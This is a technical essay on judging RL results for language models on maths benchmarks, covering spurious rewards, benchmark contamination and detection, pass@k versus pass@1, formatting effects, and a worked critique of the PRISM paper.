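If a model has already seen the answers, almost any training might help it produce them. This is one possible explanation for the results in *Spurious Rewards*, one of the papers with a doubtful baseline. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several rules for assigning rewards. Under the random rule, a coin flip decided whether each answer was rewarded. The wrong-answer rule used questions on which the model's most common answer was incorrect, and rewarded that answer. The format rule rewarded any answer in a box.

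| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Format only | 13.8 | 10.3 |

On AIME 2025, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The gains are smaller than on AIME 2024 partly because AIME 2025 is harder. With the baselines from Hochlehnert and colleagues, which differ somewhat from Shao and colleagues' own, a 10.2-point gain on AIME 2024 corresponds to about 5.3 points on AIME 2025. The 4.5-point gain is close to that, while the 0.4-point loss is well below it.

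Shao and colleagues trace the gain to GRPO's clipping rule, which under random rewards makes a model do more of what it already tends to do. Random rewards push each token's probability up as often as down, so without clipping they should teach nothing on average. The rule blocks further updates in a direction once a token's probability has moved too far that way. Wu and colleagues give an example with limits 20% below and above the starting probability. For a token that starts at 85%, these are 68% and 102%. The probability can reach the lower limit, where clipping blocks further downward pushes, but never the upper one, so it drifts upwards. A token that starts at 50% has limits of 40% and 60%. It can reach both, so the effects roughly cancel.

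For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, and the others 28%. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6%. Forcing the model to begin with a statement that it would use Python raised its score by 15.0 points without any training.

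The evidence that clipping causes the gain is fairly good. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, scores did not rise reliably within 650 steps, although they rose with some seeds and fell with others by chance. Code explains only part of the gain, because rewarding wrong answers still improved MATH-500 scores when answers containing code received no reward.

Most spurious rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and some made them worse. Many RL papers had tested their methods mainly on Qwen models, and Shao and colleagues warned that such results might not apply to other models.

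### Freshly generated arithmetic

Wu and colleagues argue that the gains come mainly from contamination. If they came from Qwen's general mathematical strength, random rewards should also help on questions that the model can't have seen. To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, built from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and validated it on 300 others, once with five-step expressions and once with ten-step ones.

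The answers are often long decimals, so a reward only for exact matches would almost never pay out. The correct reward instead depends on how far the model's answer $a$ is from the true answer $b$:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 100 and the model writes 100.5, it loses 0.25 for the absolute error and 0.0025 for the relative error, so its reward is about 0.75.

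With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most marginal gains, which faded as the expressions grew from five steps to ten. Rewards that favoured wrong answers over right ones quickly ruined performance.

This is strong evidence that correct rewards can teach a model something on questions it has never seen. It is weaker evidence that memory explains the MATH-500 result, because the arithmetic task also uses different training questions and needs precise calculation, which code that the model can't run does little to help. A closer test would be to give a few hundred new problems in the style of MATH-500 to the model that Shao and colleagues trained with random rewards.

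Wu and colleagues also found that answers before and after RL were much more alike on MATH-500 than on the arithmetic questions, which they interpret as retrieval from memory. But the same difference also appeared with correct rewards, so it may mostly reflect how much answers to each kind of question vary.

### The dispute since then

Later studies have supported parts of each account. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internal layers of Qwen models and argues that spurious rewards activate shortcuts to stored answers. By contrast, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. It also notes that none of its datasets appear among the listed training sources of Qwen2.5-Math, but this is reassuring only if the list is complete, and the partial-question test is a more direct check.

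Two studies found gains from spurious rewards outside the Qwen family. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a Llama model improved on two kinds of logic puzzle, although it almost never wrote code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2 on prompts with random tokens in place of the mathematics question, and assigned rewards by coin flip. Held-out accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but the outcome was very different with the random tokens alone.

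The 68.5% is the top of a range, so a typical run may have gained less. Even so, such a rise with no real questions and no useful rewards suggests that training can bring out an ability the model already has. That ability could include recalling test answers, so the result doesn't rule out memorization. These results also show that finding no effect in one Llama or OLMo model is poor evidence about its whole family.

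*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review published in October, treats the cause as an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. I think that is right, and several causes probably contribute. The size of the effect matters more than its cause when reading a curve. On MATH-500, correct rewards raised the score by only 7.7 points more than random ones did, so most of the 29.1-point rise is not evidence that the model learned from correct feedback. Shao and colleagues warn in their revised abstract, from February 2026, that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect real improvements in capability.

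### How RL can hide contamination

Researchers could try to avoid the problem by checking a finished model for contamination. Many detectors measure how confident the model is on the test questions, since models tend to be more confident about text they were trained on, but RL weakens this signal.

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on ordinary data plus half the questions from six benchmarks, with solutions by a stronger model. They then ran GRPO on clean questions. The table gives the average score on the six benchmarks.

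| Fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning | After GRPO on clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| No test questions | 38.4% | 40.5% |
| Half the test questions included | 47.2% | 45.6% |

Contamination inflated the score by 8.8 points, and about 5 points of that inflation remained after GRPO. The detectors' accuracy generally fell after GRPO and kept falling as training continued to 156 steps. Accuracy here is the chance that a detector rates a question the model has seen as more suspicious than one it hasn't, so guessing would score 50%. Before GRPO, the best detector averaged 89%, and several simpler ones about 73%.

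GRPO made the model similarly confident on seen and unseen questions, so the two groups were hard to tell apart. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to the clipped objective that GRPO shares with many other RL methods. A simpler method without the clipped objective left the groups distinguishable, and adding that objective made it harder to detect which questions the model had seen.

In a separate experiment, the test questions appeared only in the RL training data. The average score was 39.7%, compared with 40.5% for RL without those questions, so a short run of RL on test questions didn't noticeably inflate the score. Longer runs might, and detectors for this kind of leak are new. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* describes itself as the first systematic study of the problem.

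A clean result from a detector is therefore weak evidence that an RL-trained model is uncontaminated. It is better to run the detector on the step-0 checkpoint and, where possible, on the base model before fine-tuning. Even that may not be enough, because when Wang, Li and colleagues contaminated models that already reasoned well, most detectors did little better than guessing, even though the models had no further RL.

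### What new contests can settle

Testing on new questions removes the need to detect contamination. MathArena tests models within hours or days of a contest, before developers could realistically train on the questions. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, used results from these newer contests to check AIME 2024 for contamination. They used human results to correct for differences in difficulty between years. If a model's 2025 score matches that of students at a certain rank, its 2024 score should match that of students at the same rank in 2024.

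Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than predicted. QwQ-32B-Preview exceeded its prediction by about 40 points. On HMMT, a less prominent contest, the differences between years were much smaller.

The human comparison avoids the assumption of equal odds ratios, but it assumes that questions harder for people are also harder for models. Because all the models answered the same questions, many would look contaminated at once if the 2025 questions happened to suit language models badly. That could explain some of the 10 to 20 points, but not why one model differed so much from the rest.

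Even questions from new contests may not be entirely new. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for problems similar to those in the 2025 contests and found them for eight of the 30 AIME questions and one of the 30 HMMT questions. The first AIME question, for instance, closely matches a Quora post about which bases $b$ make $b+7$ divide $9b+7$.

Eight AIME 2025 questions had similar versions online. Reportedly, these were mostly easier questions and didn't affect the overall results. This is convincing for strong models, which solve nearly everything, but less so for small ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 20% on AIME 2025, or six questions, fewer than the eight with similar versions online. Adapting a known solution is a narrower skill than solving an unfamiliar problem. Researchers who use AIME 2025 for small models should report the score with and without those eight questions.

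The other weakness is the small number of questions. MathArena's 95% interval for a model that scores 50% on AIME 2025 is ±8.9 points, but this assumes that all 120 answers, four per question, are independent. If data noise and prediction noise are equally large for a single answer, as in Wang's simple model, the interval for new questions is about ±14 points. Combining the four final-answer contests that MathArena ran in 2025 (AIME, HMMT, BRUMO and CMIMC) gives 130 questions, more than the roughly 85 needed to detect LIMR's shortfall.

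Researchers can also generate new questions, as Wu and colleagues did with arithmetic, and the supply is unlimited. But generated questions usually test a narrower skill, and a model may still solve variants of existing problems with a memorised method.

### Three checks for a new recipe

The easiest check is a test newer than all the training data, because it needs no extra training. Researchers should run it on both the baseline and the trained model, and decide in advance which contests to combine. They should then compare the gain with the one predicted from results on the older test, rather than expect the same number of points.

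The second check is to repeat the training on a model from another family, such as Llama or OLMo if the first was a Qwen model. A gain that appears only on Qwen may depend on something Qwen learned in pretraining, perhaps a useful habit or the test itself. The second model has to be strong enough to learn the task. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never beat the best of 16 attempts it made before training, even when it was trained with correct rewards.

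The third check is a control run with random rewards and everything else unchanged, including the prompts, the clipping and the number of steps. A much shorter run could miss the effect of random rewards, which took longer to work than the other rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Here is a hypothetical result, with 130 questions on the newer test.

| Model | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
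| Baseline | 30% | 20% |
| Random rewards | 38% | 21% |
| Correct rewards | 45% | 30% |

The paper's headline would probably be the 15-point gain on the older test. Random rewards produced 8 of those points, so correct rewards account for about 7. On the newer test, random rewards added almost nothing and correct rewards added 9 points. Applying the odds ratio from the older test to the newer one gives a predicted score of 32% for the model trained with correct rewards, close to the measured 30%. The gain appears to carry over to new questions, but both training runs would need repeating before anyone could rely on the 9-point figure.

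## Separating new ability from more reliable use of old ability

A model that improves on new questions may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may just solve the same kinds of problems more often. Pass@1 rises in both cases, so a rise in pass@1 doesn't show which one happened.

### How pass@1 can double with nothing newly solvable

Suppose a test has two questions. Before RL, a model has a 30% chance of solving question A and a 10% chance of solving question B. After RL, its chances are 78% and 2%. Pass@1 has doubled from 20% to 40%, but the model could solve both questions before training and still can.

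If a model solves a question with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. Averaging this over the two questions gives pass@k.

| Attempts per question | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 55% | 54% |
| 16 | 91% | 64% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 256 | 100% | 99.7% |

The trained model does much better than the original with one attempt. With 16 attempts it does much worse, because it has become less reliable on question B. With 256 attempts, the trained and original models are almost level. A lower pass@k after training therefore means worse results for anyone who makes $k$ attempts, but it doesn't prove that the model has lost the ability altogether.

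### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to sample $k$ answers and check whether any is correct, but this gives only a yes or no for each question. A better way is to sample $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. The estimate for that question is then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ answers, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick $k$ wrong ones. With eight answers, two of them correct, there are 70 possible groups of four, and 15 contain no correct answer. Pass@4 is therefore 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into the earlier formula would give 68%. Estimates made this way are too low on average, whereas the estimator is unbiased.

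The estimator loses its advantage when $k$ equals $n$, because only one group is then possible and a single correct answer counts as a full success. Many published curves reach this point at their largest $k$, including those in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which later papers on both sides of this dispute respond to.

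Pass@256 can be very noisy on 30 AIME questions. If a model solves a question once in 256 tries on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in any particular batch of 256. With six such questions, chance alone gives pass@256 a standard deviation of 3.9 points, and the difference between two such models has a standard deviation of 5.6 points.

### Lucky guesses

Large values of $k$ also reward guessing. Each AIME question has only 1,000 possible answers, so picking numbers at random would solve 23% of the questions with 256 guesses each and 64% with 1,024. Models don't guess blindly on every attempt, but a model whose wrong answers vary more has more chances to hit the right one by accident. This probably favours the model before RL, since RL usually makes answers less varied.

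Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts per question on AIME 2024 and checked whether correct answers came from guessing. They removed questions that a model could occasionally answer without showing any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining questions, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model answered seven of these and had at least one sound solution for five; one other was unclear. The RL model answered six and had at least one sound solution for four. On the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had a sound solution for 24 of 25 and the RL model for 23 of 25.

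Lucky answers therefore inflate both models' scores on AIME, but they don't obviously explain the base model's lead. A stricter measure would count an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are sound, but sound reasoning can be hard to define. In one solution that Yue and colleagues present as correct, the base model adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, leaving the right answer. Because the method is also right, graders could reasonably disagree about whether the reasoning is sound.

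Programming problems largely avoid this issue, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming as in mathematics.

### When base models overtake trained ones

Yue and colleagues compared base models with RL-trained versions on six mathematics tests, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The trained models led with one attempt per problem ($k = 1$), but the curves crossed as $k$ increased, and the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. They concluded that current RL makes models find correct answers more efficiently but doesn't give them new reasoning abilities.

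They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others.

| RL step | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The 5.2-point fall in pass@256 is a net loss of about 43 questions. Even if the first and last checkpoints had different results on 250 questions, this loss would be 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably real for this run. But most of it came after the gain in pass@1. By step 150, pass@1 had risen by 14.9 points and pass@256 had fallen by only 0.8.

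A comparison of six RL methods on the same data gives less support to the strongest version of the claim, that base models always score higher at large $k$. Three of the six methods had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the 821 problems, and all six did on MATH500. These leads are at most 1.2 points, so the safest reading is that pass@256 hardly changed while pass@1 more than doubled. This supports the view that RL mainly improved reliability, but not that it must narrow what a model can solve.

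Yue and colleagues also compared which questions two models solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 questions, and the RL model solved 19 of those and no others. This is weak evidence by itself, because if chance decided which model solved each of the other four, the same model would solve all four one time in eight. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, a different RL model failed four that its starting model had solved and solved one that its starting model had not.

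Less varied sampling explains only part of the crossing. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They also tested a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and its curve was above the base model's at every $k$, which shows that the method can detect a model with wider abilities.

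### Questions the base model never solved

GRPO learns nothing from a question when all the model's sampled answers are wrong, but training on other questions can make the model more likely to answer that one correctly. If it then samples a correct answer, training can reinforce that answer.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* argues that real gains in reasoning do happen and that a falling pass@256 hides them. If one of the model's eight training answers to a question is correct, its success rate on that question is probably near 12.5%, and at that rate pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on the question can improve pass@1 but can barely improve pass@256. It also makes the model's answers less varied, which can stop it from solving other questions.

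The paper's experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit this account. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and Minerva rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The researchers also updated the model only on questions where all eight of its answers were wrong, giving each answer a reward of −1 so that the model could still learn from them. Pass@256 then ended above the base model's on the harder tests.

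The proposed method, which gives more weight to questions with few or no correct answers, has less clear results. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three questions, while ordinary GRPO solved two fewer questions than the base model. On OlympiadBench (675 questions) and Minerva (272 questions), the method only matched the base model. Both scored 78.5% on OlympiadBench, and the method scored 81.1% on Minerva against the base model's 80.9%. Each result comes from one training run, and both AIME differences are too small to be conclusive.

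Showing that one particular question has become solvable also requires care. Suppose a model gets a question wrong in all 256 attempts before training and right $c$ times in 256 attempts afterwards. If its true chance of success never changed, the probability that all $c$ correct answers would fall in the later batch is

$$P = \frac{\binom{256}{c}}{\binom{512}{c}}$$

| Correct answers after training | Probability with no real change |
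|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 7 | 0.7% |

One correct answer is almost no evidence of a new ability, but five are reasonably good evidence. With many questions, the model will still get five correct answers on a few of them by luck. Researchers can estimate how many by sampling a second batch of 256 answers from the base model on the questions it failed. Any questions it now solves would have looked like new abilities if the second batch had come from a trained model.

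### Where the disagreement lies

Other work reports wider gains from RL. Du and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. *ProRL* reports that prolonged RL can expand what a model can solve, and Wen and colleagues argue that verifiable rewards encourage correct reasoning as well as correct answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) compares ordinary RL with a curriculum that accounts for what the model can currently solve. Ordinary RL left average pass@256 slightly below the base model's, whereas the curriculum made more problems solvable within 256 attempts. These results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, who studied existing RL methods and suggested that longer training or better exploration might achieve more.

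Some evidence for new abilities comes from tests that stop at too small a $k$. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that RL versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B stayed well ahead of their starting models up to $k = 16$, and presents this as a sign of stronger reasoning. The gap narrowed for Qwen2.5-1.5B. But curves can cross beyond $k = 16$. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B experiments above, the GRPO model led the base model on AIME 2025 at eight attempts, was level at 16 and was behind from 32 onwards.

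At the other extreme, *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) claims in its subtitle that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k. This would be too strong as a rule about average test scores, because the method that favours rarely solved questions improved pass@k on MATH-500 at every value of k from 1 to 256, though only by 0.4 points at 256.

Much of the dispute depends on what "could not solve" means. If a model fails 256 times out of 256, its true chance of success could still be as high as 1.2%. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a question from 0.1% to 50%. Someone who gave the base model 256 attempts would probably see it fail every time and call this a new ability. With 5,000 attempts, the base model would almost certainly succeed at least once, and the same change would count as better reliability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random text would eventually contain a correct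 solution. Anyone claiming a new ability therefore needs to state how many attempts the base model was given, and should choose a number that somebody might realistically use.

### One run, three measures

Even with the number of attempts fixed, a single training run can support different interpretations. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how pretraining affects later RL. One of its models has 20 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active at a time, and was pretrained with a penalty on unlikely wrong tokens. The table gives this model's AIME 2024 scores during RL. All three measures come from the same 128 answers per question, and the majority vote takes the most common one.

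| RL step | avg@128 | Majority vote | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7% | 20.0% | 38.0% |
| 200 | 8.7% | 20.0% | 42.7% |
| 300 | 9.8% | 20.0% | 35.3% |
| 400 | 11.9% | 23.3% | 38.4% |
| 500 | 11.1% | 23.3% | 38.8% |
| 600 | 12.3% | 20.0% | 39.2% |
| 700 | 12.8% | 20.0% | 40.8% |
| 800 | 13.5% | 23.3% | 41.4% |
| 900 | 14.1% | 20.0% | 40.4% |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 23.3% | 44.0% |

Average accuracy more than doubled and rose at almost every step. The majority vote was right on six or seven questions throughout, so someone who relied on it would have seen almost no improvement. This can happen because raising accuracy from 40% to 90% on one question doesn't change a vote that was already right, and raising it from 2% to 20% on another doesn't change the vote if the same wrong answer appears 30% of the time.

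In the pass@64 column, the gain depends heavily on where the comparison starts. The gain to step 1,000 is 5.9 points from step 100, 1.2 points from step 200 and 8.6 points from step 300. Kendall's rank test, from the section on trends, uses all ten checkpoints. The later checkpoint scores higher in 35 of the 45 pairs, about 2.2 standard deviations more than expected if there were no trend, so pass@64 probably did rise on these questions during this run.

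AIME's small size may partly explain the flat majority vote. On OlympiadBench, the same model's majority-vote accuracy rose from 40.2% to 49.5%, and its average accuracy rose from 27.2% to 39.9%. Pass@64 rose only from 70.8% to 72.1%, which fits a gain mostly in reliability.

Wu, Wang and colleagues also ran RL on a model of the same size with ordinary pretraining. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024 followed almost the same path, from 6.4% to 15.2%, but its pass@64 fell from 38.2% to 34.6%. Judged only by average accuracy, the two runs would look equivalent, while pass@64 alone might suggest that RL expands ability in one model and shrinks it in the other. The final pass@64 gap of 9.4 points is about three questions, and there was only one training run per model, so it isn't good evidence that the change in pretraining made the difference.

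### How much of a gain is formatting

Better answer formatting can also look like better reasoning, as the section on baselines explained. Du and colleagues measured the two separately in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their strict score counted only correct answers inside the markers checked by the training reward. Their lenient score also counted correct answers in other forms.

They also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into features people can often interpret. The features that RL strengthened mostly corresponded to things like line breaks, arithmetic symbols and the edges of formulas. As a test, the researchers boosted these features in the model from before RL training.

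| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Answers with the markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before RL, features boosted | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

The strict score more than tripled, while the lenient score rose by 3.3 points. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, the test had about 120 questions, so the lenient score's rise is about four questions and could easily be chance. The strict score is roughly the lenient score multiplied by the share of answers with the markers. On that basis, formatting accounts for between 87% and 98% of the strict score's gain, depending on which factor changes first in the calculation.

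Boosting the features reproduced the whole effect without any RL, which is strong evidence that a short run mainly taught this model how to present its answers. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about arithmetic, that RL changes a model's final outputs but not how it represents reasoning errors internally.

Du and colleagues next asked whether the base model could already solve the problems that it answered correctly after RL. For a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they found 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model.

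| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k | 24% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model could solve all 29 problems, so RL improved reliability on them. But they weren't very hard for the base model, since a random attempt succeeded almost a quarter of the time, so the result is little evidence about harder tests. Even for similar problems, solving 29 out of 29 is compatible with the base model being unable to solve up to about 10%.

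Another of their comparisons suggests that prompting can replace less of the RL gain on harder problems. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly matching the 76.0% that the RL model reached without examples. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the way to the RL model's 61.4%. The rest of the MATH-500 gain could still be more reliable use of old ability, but a few examples can't bring it out.

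### Restarting from a plateau

The models learned formatting first in these runs, and quickly. About 86% of the total strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps. Reasoning may have improved more slowly. After the restart described in the section on levelling off, Du and colleagues trained for 2,000 more steps. Accuracy on the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and the share of answers with the markers rose from 10.8% to 98.3%.

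The starting figures may describe the untrained model instead of the plateau. The paper's table labels them "base", and 10.8% is close to the untrained model's 9.2% but far from the 53.3% at the end of the earlier run. This uncertainty makes little difference to the lenient score, which would still show a gain of 10 points over the earlier run's final 30.8%.

On 120 questions, the rise from 30.0% to 40.8% means 13 more correct answers. Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons gives a standard error of about 4.3 points, so the gain is probably real for this model, although it comes from one training run. Du and colleagues describe it as a modest genuine improvement in reasoning. It seems to be more than a formatting improvement, but a higher score with one attempt per question is not evidence of new ability. Testing for new ability would require measuring the base model's pass@k on the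 newly solved questions, as in the GSM8K experiment.

### When reliability is the gain that matters

A user who asks a question once and can't check the answer benefits only from greater reliability. In the two-question example, the untrained model needs more than four attempts at question A to match the trained model's single attempt, and the extra attempts help only if the user can recognise the correct answer.

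The distinction matters more when a program can check the answers, as with software tests or formal proofs. A user can then run many attempts and keep one that passes, so they can still get a correct answer to a question the model solves only 2% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that repeated attempts are most valuable on questions the model solves only occasionally, and recommends reporting how many questions the base model solved but the trained model did not. That count is worth publishing next to the number of newly solved questions, because large gains and losses can nearly cancel out, leaving only a small change in pass@k.

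The distinction also matters for predicting what more RL could achieve. If RL only improves reliability, the base model's pass@k at large $k$ is a rough ceiling for the trained model's pass@1. In the GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 had reached 28.3% when training stopped, while the base model's pass@256 was 69.1%. Lucky guesses inflate the second figure, but a model could still improve for a long time without learning to solve anything new.

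Sometimes the intended use determines which checkpoint is better. *Understanding Diversity Collapse* followed one RL method on OlympiadBench. After five passes through the training data, the model scored 36.3% on pass@1 and 77.4% on pass@256. After 20 passes, it scored 38.5% and 73.7%. The later checkpoint is better for a single answer, and the earlier one is better for 256 attempts with a reliable checker.

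## Judging one published claim from start to finish

*PRISM*, quoted near the beginning for its still-rising curves, is a good test case for all of these checks. Runwal and colleagues at IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab published it in March 2026. They mainly study mid-training, an extra phase between pretraining and RL in which a model learns from about 27 billion tokens of higher-quality text. They mid-trained seven open models of 3 to 24 billion parameters, then trained them with GRPO, usually for 1,000 steps of 64 prompts with 16 answers each.

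Their claim about RL has two supports. Many test scores were still improving late in training, and one model, Granite-3.3, came to solve training problems that it had failed at the start. Together, they argue, these results show that RL "actively pushes the solvability boundary rather than merely polishing existing capabilities". IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power*, an article for a general audience, likewise takes the Granite result to suggest that RL can unlock new capabilities. (The article also reports that the full pipeline beat RL alone by 29 to 42 points. In the paper, 29 to 42 is the range of final average scores, and the RL stage added 8 to 12 points.)

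The run examined here has the highest average score in the paper. It starts from the 8-billion-parameter Granite-3.3, mid-trained on mathematics, code and science, then applies RL on mathematics and code only. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Test | Before RL | After RL | Gain (points) | Error on these questions | Error for new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
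| AIME 2024 | 37.2% | 40.6% | 3.4 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 28.0% | 30.9% | 2.9 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 29.1% | 52.9% | 23.7 | at most 2.8 | at most 4.8 |

### The error on each gain

The paper gives no error bars for these scores, but it contains enough information to estimate them. Runwal and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME question, and the scores correspond exactly to 714 correct answers out of 1,920 before RL and 780 after. They don't say how many answers they sampled per GPQA question, but the scores are consistent with three.

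The AIME errors for these questions are based on the assumption, as in Wang's simple model, that half the variance of a single answer is prediction noise. The errors for new questions use the earlier value of 0.2 for the spread of per-question differences. The GPQA errors are deliberately high because they don't include the benefit of testing both checkpoints on the same questions.

The GPQA gain is clearly significant, at almost five times even the larger standard error. The two AIMEs together show a gain of 3.2 points, with a standard error of 0.8 for these 60 questions and 2.6 for new ones. The score on these questions almost certainly rose, but for a claim about other contests, the gain is only 1.2 standard errors. It would be significant for that claim too if the spread of the gains across questions were below about 0.126. That is possible for two checkpoints of one model, and Runwal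 and colleagues could calculate the spread from answers they already have.

### What the GPQA gain consists of

The baseline for RL is the mid-trained checkpoint, and the AIME comparison looks fair because both checkpoints had the same sampling settings and the same limit of 32,000 tokens per answer, twice the limit in RL training. A second evaluation in the paper shows how much such settings can affect the results. It used 200 MATH500 problems, a limit of 7,680 tokens and a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. The first column of gains below comes from the scores on Runwal and colleagues' project page.

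| Model | MATH500 gain from RL, 32,000 tokens | Gain from RL, 7,680 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 3.7 points | 4.0 points |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.7 points | 21.5 points |
| Nemotron-H | 7.8 points | 21.4 points |

LLaMA's gain is larger in the second evaluation mostly because its baseline is lower. The mid-trained checkpoint scores 73.5% in the first evaluation and 43.1% in the second. Granite's gain hardly changes with the evaluation settings, which is reassuring for the AIME result.

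On GPQA, however, Granite starts at 29.1%, and picking options at random would score 25%. Several other mid-trained checkpoints score well below chance, including the versions of Granite (19.0%) and Mistral-7B (16.0%) mid-trained without science data. A model that always picked one option would be unlikely to do so badly, so these checkpoints must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read.

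In an example from the paper, the mid-trained Granite model responds to a ten-option science question by generating more options, up to the letter Z. It then writes the correct answer, repeats the whole question and starts again, until it reaches 16,384 tokens. After RL, it answers the same question correctly in 811 tokens. Runwal and colleagues attribute the loops to unfamiliar prompt structures, and note that their RL training penalised repetition and failure to stop.

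How much of the 23.7-point gain formatting could explain depends on how often the mid-trained checkpoint failed to give a readable answer, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose the RL-trained model always gives one. If the checkpoint failed 45% of the time, its readable answers were already as accurate as the trained model's, and formatting would explain the entire gain. If it failed 20% of the time, making every answer readable would raise the baseline only to 36.4%, so formatting would explain 7.3 points.

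Runwal and colleagues suspect that layout matters. In a different set of runs, they varied the instruction templates around the science questions, and they credit the GPQA improvements there mainly to this variety. That variety can't explain the gain in the run examined here, because its RL data contained no science questions. A 23.7-point gain in science from training on mathematics and code suggests that the model learned something general, which may be to reason more carefully or to finish its response and state its choice.

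Some of the final score reflects more than formatting. After the same kind of RL, a Granite model mid-trained without science data reached only 35.5%. RL had given both models the same chance to learn to finish their answers, so the 17-point gap between them probably comes from the science data. The gap is good evidence that mid-training on science helps, but it doesn't show that RL added any scientific ability.

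It is unclear how much RL improved the original Granite's science score without mid-training. According to the paper, the model ended about 5 points below the one that had mid-training before RL, which implies a rise from 22.6% to roughly 46%. A rise that large would suggest that pretraining had already supplied much of the knowledge. But the project page describes the original model's science gains as minimal.

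### Other runs as stand-ins for repeats

The paper reports no repeats with new training seeds, but it includes 12 related RL runs on three models, each with two kinds of mid-training and two RL mixes. AIME scores rose by 1.6 to 12.0 points in all 24 comparisons with the mid-trained checkpoints, so a lucky seed can't explain the gains.

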